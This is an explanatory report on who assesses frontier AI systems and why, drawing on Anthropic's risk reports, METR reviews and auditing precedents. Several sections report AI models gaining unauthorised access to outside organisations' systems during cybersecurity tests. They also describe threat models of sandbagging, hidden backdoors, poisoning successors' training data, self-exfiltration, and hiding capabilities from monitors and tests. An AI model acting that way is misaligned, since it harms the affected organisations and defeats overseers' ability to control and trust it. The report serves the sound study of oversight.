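# Internal and External AI Assessment, for Risk Management and for Regulatory Enforcement

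## Who assesses AI systems, and what the results are used for

An AI assessment is a structured examination of an AI system or of the company behind it. Examples include tests of a model, audits of a company's records and reviews of its published safety claims. Companies use assessments to decide what to release and with what precautions, and governments use them to find out whether a company has met its legal duties. Anyone who wants an assessment has to decide whether the company's own staff or outsiders should carry it out, and what the results may be used for.

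In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, Bogen (2025) complained that people use words like "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably and end up expecting different things from the same exercise. Strictly, an evaluation tests what a model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. An audit checks claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points.

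### One question before a release

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model on 1 September, gives the company's answer and much of the work behind it.

Anthropic distinguishes two abilities a model might have. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 is the ability to stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of these kinds.

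Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, with outside help on some. It developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. Experts in chemical and biological defence also worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insight comparable to a world-leading expert's.

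Anthropic decided to treat the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and said it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". In June, it had already written that the CB-2 judgement was "much less clear" for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models. Anthropic released the new model as Fable 5.1 for everyone, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology, and as Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser safeguards. It kept this arrangement for the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

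Anthropic set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and made the decision. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside researchers examined the public evidence and made nonbinding recommendations that the company develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments.

### The assessors, and what they can examine

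An assessor can look at the model itself, the product that people use, or the company's practices. In the weapons case, Anthropic had its experts work mainly with a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what information the model could provide. The product is Fable 5.1, including the filters that block dangerous requests. The practices include how the company protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, from theft. Assessments of the three can reach different results. A dangerous model can be reasonably safe as a product while its filters work, but those filters offer little protection if somebody steals the weights.

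Assessors can also examine a company's documents. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research centre Simula looked at how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, without testing the models. It compared the reporting with earlier system cards and with those of OpenAI and Google.

A company's own assessors can, in principle, examine everything, and they may belong to more than one team. Bogen describes the "three lines of defence" common in corporate governance: developers manage the risks of what they build, a risk or compliance department gives them tools and oversees them, and in-house auditors check whether the arrangement works. An in-house auditor whose job is to reduce business risk has different incentives from an engineer with a launch deadline, although both work for the same company.

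A company can also hire an outside firm to assess its AI systems. The contract gives the assessor access to documents, staff and unreleased products, but also an incentive to keep the company as a client. HireVue, which sells AI for assessing job applicants, hired the audit firm ORCAA to check its claims about bias. HireVue required people to accept a legal agreement before reading the report, which did not state how much influence HireVue had over how ORCAA described its findings.

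Independent organisations, such as universities, newspapers and advocacy groups, can often work without the company's permission and publish what they find. But they can usually test only the public version of a system after its release, when it may already have done harm. Some negotiate more access, such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models in partnership with their developers. METR has warned against mistaking this work for meaningful oversight.

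Government institutes may bring the state's expertise without its power to compel companies. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. The details stayed secret on grounds of "commercial sensitivities", and Bogen rated the arrangement only moderately independent because its contractual terms were so unclear.

Regulators can compel companies to cooperate and can penalise them, but they often rely on examinations carried out by others. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and the auditor must reach one of three verdicts: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

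Auditors classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the company. In a first-party assessment, the company assesses its own system. A second-party assessor works under contract to the company, and a third-party assessor is more independent. In practice, second and third parties are hard to distinguish.

### Managing risk and enforcing rules

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines risk management as the set of activities that eliminate a risk or reduce its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. An organisation first decides what it is trying to protect and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each outcome would be, compares each risk with what it will accept, and reduces those that are too high. Assessments mostly supply evidence for the analysis. A company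 uses them for risk management when their results determine what it builds, fixes, restricts, delays or releases.

A company can choose precautions based on an assessment that a model may well be dangerous, without being certain. Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has CB-1 abilities. It assumed that Mythos 5.1 had them and applied the matching protections, including real-time filters, access controls and security against theft of the weights.

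An authority uses an assessment for enforcement when it relies on the result to establish whether a company met a legal duty, and to impose consequences if it did not. A tentative finding will often not be enough for this purpose. Bogen notes that an assessment meant to support enforcement may have to establish a specific set of facts, or show that a system's outputs crossed a threshold fixed in advance. A search for unforeseen harms instead needs a wide range of testers who are free to explore the system as they choose. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a chapter of the AI accountability report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, identifies one kind of inquiry that is well suited to enforcement: checking whether a system performs as its maker claims. That question tends to have a yes-or-no answer, and US consumer protection law already offers remedies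 for false claims.

It is tempting to pair the two choices off, with insiders managing risk and outsiders enforcing rules. But all four combinations exist.

| | To manage risk | To enforce rules |
|---|---|---|
| The company assesses | Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 for weapons-related abilities and chooses safeguards to match | Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, requires companies to assess the AI systems they deploy for discrimination |
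| Outsiders assess | Researchers review Anthropic's weapons judgement and offer advice | New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools |

Under the Colorado act, a company that deploys AI has to describe for itself the AI's intended uses, the potential risks, and how the company measures and reduces bias. The act links this work to a presumption that the company took "reasonable care", so a self-assessment can matter in a legal dispute. In the EU, the provider can also carry out the conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets legal requirements.

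New York's Local Law 144 leaves less to the company. The auditor must have had no part in using or developing the tool, no employment relationship with its vendor and no financial interest in the company under audit. The law also prescribes the measurement, an "impact ratio":

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.6. A settlement in an enforcement case can require a company to use an outside reviewer. When the US Department of Justice settled a case against Meta in 2022 over discriminatory housing advertisements, Meta had to hire an independent reviewer to check its quarterly compliance reports against metrics the two sides had negotiated. Meta could propose the reviewer, and the government could object and ask the court to choose another.

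A single assessment can belong in two cells of the table. Anthropic's weapons tests guide its release decisions and are part of the framework it uses to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, outside auditors would have checked a developer's compliance and suggested improvements to its controls in the same report, which the attorney general could have asked to see.

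### From financial audit to frontier models

Much of the thinking about AI assessment borrows from financial audit, where companies and investors rely on accounts that an outside firm has checked, and where the firm can face liability for false assurance. Researchers have also documented conflicts of interest in financial audit. Algorithm audits also draw on field experiments on housing discrimination, in which researchers tested whether landlords and agents treated otherwise similar applicants differently. The best-known early algorithm audit, Gender Shades, compared how often commercial systems misidentified the gender of faces across combinations of gender and skin tone. Its researchers credit that narrow focus with pushing three major providers to substantially reduce the gaps in error rates between groups.

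Those audits measured a harm that somebody had already identified. General-purpose models are harder to assess because they acquire abilities their developers did not intend. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing such models for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers would test whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it is inclined to do so. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including help with acquiring weapons. After a bad result, a developer might delay a training run, change the training method or hold back a release.

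Shevlane and colleagues wanted both developers and outsiders to test AI models. They saw "no substitute for internal model evaluation", because insiders know more about a model and have deeper access to it. They also wanted developers to open models to outside researchers, and governments to mandate external audits of both the models and the developers' own risk assessments. They acknowledged that the supply of external auditors was underdeveloped, that testers could miss abilities nobody had yet learned to bring out, and that a developer could train a model specifically to pass, much as Volkswagen had rigged its cars for emissions tests.

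NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), another chapter of the accountability report, reached a similar position after a round of public comment. The agency found internal evaluation more mature than external evaluation, and recognised the benefit of insiders' access to relevant material. But it judged self-assessment "unlikely to be sufficient", because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. It said an audit should check, among other things, whether the system is fit for its purpose and performs as claimed, whether its data are good enough, and whether the company has reduced the risks sufficiently. The audit should also check whether somebody with real power, and no direct part in building or running the system, reviews it internally, so an external audit would partly test whether internal review works.

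### Four qualities of an assessment

The choice of assessor and the choice of purpose both affect how much independence, access, expertise and accountability an assessment has.

Independence is the assessor's freedom from the company under review. Bogen considers who controls what the assessor examines, which questions they may ask and whether the findings become public, as well as whether the assessor hopes for a long-term relationship with the company. An external assessment can lack independence in all these respects. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

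Access is the clearest advantage internal assessors have over external ones. An assessor's access can range from typing questions into a public chatbot to inspecting weights, training data and internal records. Studies that Ziosi and colleagues review find that testing a system only through its inputs and outputs tends to miss risks. However, deeper access increases the risk of leaks and theft.

Expertise is the skill to run a test and interpret the results. A weapons assessment needs virologists and chemists, as well as people who are good at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. When science fellows on Anthropic's staff tried to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1, they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. Testers without that knowledge might well have reported that the model was safer. Ziosi and colleagues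 find that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous external evaluations.

A company's safety team is accountable to its management, and NTIA observed that the effect of internal evaluations depends on how the company communicates them internally and how much management cares. Enforcement makes both the company and the assessor more accountable, but it also affects which questions assessors want to take on. One commenter told NTIA that if AI auditors face liability for false assurance, as financial auditors do, their audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry. Experts still disagree too much to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. One chemist gave a model a 0, while two others rated it as highly as a knowledgeable specialist.

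## How companies assess their own systems

A company has to decide what to do with a model it has built even when experts disagree about how dangerous the model is. At least twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that state which risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses certain thresholds. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.4 has been in effect since 8 July 2026. The details differ, but companies usually develop a threat model, test the AI model and its safeguards, and write an argument before their leaders make a decision.

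### From threat model to decision

A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July and has three threat models. The first is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to important systems deliberately does lasting damage. The other two are the automation of AI research and the production of chemical and biological weapons.

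A company's threat model determines what it tests. For misalignment, Anthropic listed eight routes to serious harm. For example, a model might sandbag (deliberately underperform) on safety research, hide backdoors in code for a later model to use, poison the training data of its successors, or copy itself out of the company's control. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the list useful but not sufficient for the weight Anthropic put on it, since addressing eight known routes gives little assurance about a route nobody has thought of. thezvi also found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threat models and concentrated on intended harm, when recent failures at OpenAI had mostly involved incidental harm.

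Companies then test the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models, describes a two-stage process. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that tests below the threshold skips the second stage, so if the test misses a dangerous capability, the company may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

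Small choices in testing can greatly change the result. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, based on one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts, which is closer to how people use a model, and got about 0.72.

Tests also become less informative as AI systems improve. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic expects automated research to start becoming a problem when AI doubles the pace of progress. The company believes its own research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests can no longer show whether this is right, because they have stopped registering gains in ability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it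 plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Testing safeguards mostly means trying to defeat them. Anthropic relies on filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping people make weapons, and testers look for ways past these filters. Its safeguards against misalignment largely monitor what models do and confine them. Anthropic automatically reviews transcripts afterward, runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and reviews changes to its code.

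The company then explains its reasoning in a risk report. Unlike a system card, the report covers the company's models together, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months.

Leadership takes the last step. Anthropic's framework lets the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, veto large advances in capability. The August report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and senior people argued for and against the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report, but it had not asked for one in August.

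### The argument in Anthropic's August report

The misalignment section gives a detailed example of such an argument. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Honest mistakes do not count.

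Anthropic then sorts misalignment by whether the company knows about it and by how widely it occurs. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training and testing should bring it to light. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product of three terms:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

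Total risk is the sum of the risks of each kind. As thezvi pointed out, this is true by definition, and nobody knows how to measure the individual risks. Anthropic describes them in words instead of numbers, mostly in five of its eight main claims.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low expected harm | Likely |
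| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Each claim has its own evidence. For the "very unlikely" in the bottom row, Anthropic gives four arguments: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, how it trained these models, and its assessment of their behaviour. Each argument on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely", which is reasonable as long as they do not share a weakness. They might share one, because a model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well throughout the behavioural assessment, and earlier models could have done the same.

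Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and act without leaving signs that a monitor could find. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing the steps down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they did. The company acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. As thezvi pointed out, a model with strong covert capabilities could conceal them in the tests.

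The two remaining claims are that the threat model covers enough, and that the risk from misalignment somebody has engineered on purpose is low.

Anthropic also states four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and do more harm, than Anthropic expects. A critic can match each limitation to the claim it would weaken, which is the main advantage of writing the argument as a set of claims.

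Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of those arguments.

Before publication, Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review the draft, with access to internal documents, staff messages and the company's code. The review took 24 minutes. It called the section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It also criticized Anthropic for redacting all of one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair, and wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. A Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest in assessing Claude models,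 as the review acknowledged. But few human reviewers could get through that much internal material in a day.

### What insiders can see and do

The August report also revealed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic's staff already use it heavily, including to write software and generate training data. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outside assessments that begin at a model's release would not cover Model 2. Insiders can examine such a model from the start, and Anthropic has a review process for models before staff begin to use them, but it had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2.

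Insiders also have the records of their tests. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Staff found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three were the only ones.

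Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity.

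No outsider could have run that search without the company's cooperation, but outsiders played a part in it twice. Anthropic began its original review after similar trouble at OpenAI, and it found the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with METR. The records had been there all along, but it took an outside event to make somebody look. A company has some reason not to look if it may have to disclose what it finds.

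Finally, a company's own staff can act on what they find. They can change its training or tighten its security the same day, while an outside assessor would have to recommend those changes to the company. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, it contained the problem within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the cybersecurity incidents to lax operational security and to models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and reported changes the company had made within about a month.

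The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but "do not replace" them, because internal teams know their systems and development processes so well. It sees three roles for outside assessors: confirming the company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, testing the same safety claims with their own methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks, for instance in classified fields.

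The Forum represents the companies being assessed, and its guidance lets them decide when an outside assessment is appropriate. But it points out that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if it depends on trade secrets, and that a reviewer who works from documents sees how the company designed its safeguards, which may not be how they operate. The Forum's argument shows that companies have to assess their own systems, but not that anyone should accept the results on trust.

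### Building independence into a company

A safety team that reports to the head of a product has to bring bad news to the person who most wants to launch the product. Companies can reduce this problem by having the team report to someone else, or by having people who did not write an assessment review it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's pilot report on misalignment, two other employees reviewed it, and the company published their review alongside one by METR. Anthropic also gave its internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it had redacted from the public version of its Mythos Preview risk report, and asked the team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A separate policy is meant to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the company's safety framework.

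Banks ran into the same problem earlier. They use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who build a model generally want the bank to use it. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It advised that the people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. The regulators called the goal "effective challenge" and thought it depended on reviewers' incentives and competence, and on their influence, since a bank can easily ignore a reviewer with no standing. Developers could still do some of the validation if someone independent reviewed that work critically.

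That guidance concerns individual models. An internal audit function examines the company's overall governance, including whether the safety team does what the company says it does. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and in principle has unrestricted access to internal information. Internal audit goes back to the 1930s and is standard in listed companies and banks, but the paper found little evidence that anyone was checking frontier AI companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

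Such auditors could work at three levels. Audits of the model, for example of whether its capability tests are valid, address the source of the danger most directly, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems check protections such as access controls, monitoring and the security of the model's weights. Audits of governance examine who can stop a release and whether warnings reach them. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest, but a well-governed company can still have a dangerous model.

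A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an internal chief audit executive direct outside specialists. In-house auditors expose fewer secrets than an outside firm would, but their independence is more open to doubt. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the shared arrangement, because the company can give its own auditors the most sensitive material and show the specialists less. Timing is also a difficulty, because major model releases come roughly every 110 days and an annual audit would happen only about once every three releases.

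The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can decide whether its internal auditors do the checking.

### How well companies have done

Anthropic began deploying models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk with its models to provide training feedback. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic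 worries about.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a Claude model to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about. Its February risk report had not considered the feedback platforms, and it has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

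The episode is evidence both for and against self-assessment. Anthropic had strong incentives to get its biological safeguards right, but it missed a gap in them for eleven months, and its first risk report gave too favourable a rating as a result. But Anthropic also published the failure in embarrassing detail. thezvi had doubted that risk reports would be worth much, but came to value them because they contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

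Companies' test reports have often been less informative. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, but the company did not explain what result would have indicated that the model could give novices that help. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison, and concluded that the model was not dangerous in this respect. Anthropic stated thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. The results may have been consistent with safety, but the reports did not show why.

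The companies may also have underestimated what their models could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, but an underestimate of that size could make a model appear to be below a threshold it had crossed.

The frameworks that set the thresholds also have weaknesses. Researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

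Companies can also rewrite their commitments. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" a threat actor, until the company narrowed it to AI that can stand in for scarce specialists. In the August report, the company wrote that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, and Anthropic did so openly. But a threshold set in advance is meant to bind the company when the result is inconvenient, and it cannot do that if the company can change it when a model comes close to meeting it.

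The usual reply is that the field is young, and the researchers who scored the frameworks allowed that low marks may be natural compared with industries that have decades of practice. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who investigates AI incidents with METR, would therefore put less effort into verifying those claims for now and more into producing and publishing evidence. Companies could do much of that work themselves.

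The field's youth is a good explanation for weak tests of misalignment, because nobody yet knows how to do them well, but it is less of an excuse for weak frameworks. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. Anthropic also didn't need new science to discover that its classifiers were off. Systems auditors routinely check that controls are running wherever they should be, and Gomez and colleagues note that the skills of conventional IT and security auditors transfer well to this work.

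## What makes an outside assessor independent

An outside assessor does not work for the company but can still depend on it, as outside auditors do in most industries that use them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounts, credit ratings, food safety and timber among the markets where the audited firm picks the auditor, pays the auditor and receives the report. Brundage and co-authors (2026) found that AI systems get even less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

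In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Even when an evaluator meets these conditions, the company can still influence the assessment by picking a sympathetic assessor, narrowing the question or editing the answer. Assessors can also go easy on friends at the company without having any financial ties to it.

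### Control over the work

Frontier AI companies mostly choose their own assessors. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with others. A company that can choose its assessor doesn't need to pressure one, because it can look for one that already shares its views. Assessors know this, and a reputation for leniency can bring them work.

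A company that chooses the timing has a similar advantage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off assessment when they expect a good result. Even if every review were honest, the published reviews would then give too favorable a picture, because companies would have avoided review when they expected a bad result. A fixed schedule removes some of this discretion, but it also gives a company time to tidy up before each visit. Food and drug inspectors, and the inspectors who check that nuclear material is not going into weapons, deal with this by arriving unannounced. An AI company would find that harder to accommodate, since it might have to vet the visitors, set up devices for them or pause a training run at short notice.

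The scope of an assessment can matter as much as the assessor's independence. New York City's law on hiring tools regulates both, but Bogen and two co-authors write in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behavior. Even an independent auditor can do little good if someone else has set the scope badly. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let evaluators request any further information they need, and have the company give a specific reason for each refusal.

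METR's recent work on Anthropic shows how much editing rights can vary, even between the same two organisations. For a short evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. For a review published in October, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but the effect of a veto is hard to judge from outside because readers never see a review that was vetoed.

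The terms were better by November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted extensively, but readers at least knew that information was missing and that METR had been free to share its main conclusions about risk.

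Finally, an assessor's independence depends partly on who decides when the work stops. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Early versions of their report had limitations they wanted to address, and OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. OpenAI's cooperation improved the investigation, but the investigators needed its agreement to continue. Even an unpaid evaluator can have future access to lose.

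### Why it matters who pays

Suppose an audit firm finds a serious problem at a client. To illustrate the incentives with invented figures, say the firm has a 50% chance of losing a 2 million contract if it reports the problem, and a 10% chance of being exposed if it hides the problem. Exposure would cost the firm 5 million in damages and lost business.

expected loss from reporting = 0.5 × 2 million = 1 million

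expected loss from hiding = 0.1 × 5 million = 0.5 million

So the auditor is better off financially hiding the problem unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. At 20%, hiding and reporting both have an expected cost of 1 million. Assigning auditors to clients at random lowers the cost of reporting instead. If the client can neither drop the auditor nor hire it again, an adverse report costs the auditor nothing.

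| Arrangement | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, 10% chance of exposure | 1 million | 0.5 million | Hide |
| Client chooses, 30% chance of exposure | 1 million | 1.5 million | Report |
| Random assignment, 10% chance of exposure | 0 | 0.5 million | Report |

An evaluator's incentive to report honestly depends heavily on the size of the client. If the contract were worth 6 million, reporting would cost an expected 3 million, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 60% for honesty to be the more profitable choice. Only a few companies build frontier models, so any one of them is likely to be a large client for a specialist evaluator. The chance of exposure is also probably low, since few outsiders could repeat a test that relied on confidential access. Both facts give the evaluator worse incentives than an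 accountant with two hundred small clients would have.

Real assessors care about more than money, and few would hide a serious finding outright. But an assessor can call a failure a limitation, or decide that one more test isn't worth the trouble. Assessors may favor a client in these ways without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

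AI evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from the companies they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, generally asks clients to pay a fair market price because it believes a mature industry should pay its evaluators properly. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in them. These rules remove the cruder conflicts of interest, but an evaluator can still lose future business by disappointing a client, as in the example above.

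METR doesn't charge the companies it assesses, but they could withdraw the access its research depends on. It also relies on donors, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as too unpredictable and scarce to support a large field of evaluators. It proposes a common AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the initial money. Pooling the money would break the link between one company's payment and one assessor's findings. But the companies would still have to give up control of how the fund spends its money, and the Forum is their own association.

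### A trial with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested changes of this kind in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996, after judging that ordinary inspections had failed. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

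The system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

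The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the others under the old ones. There were four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
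3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

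To score accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

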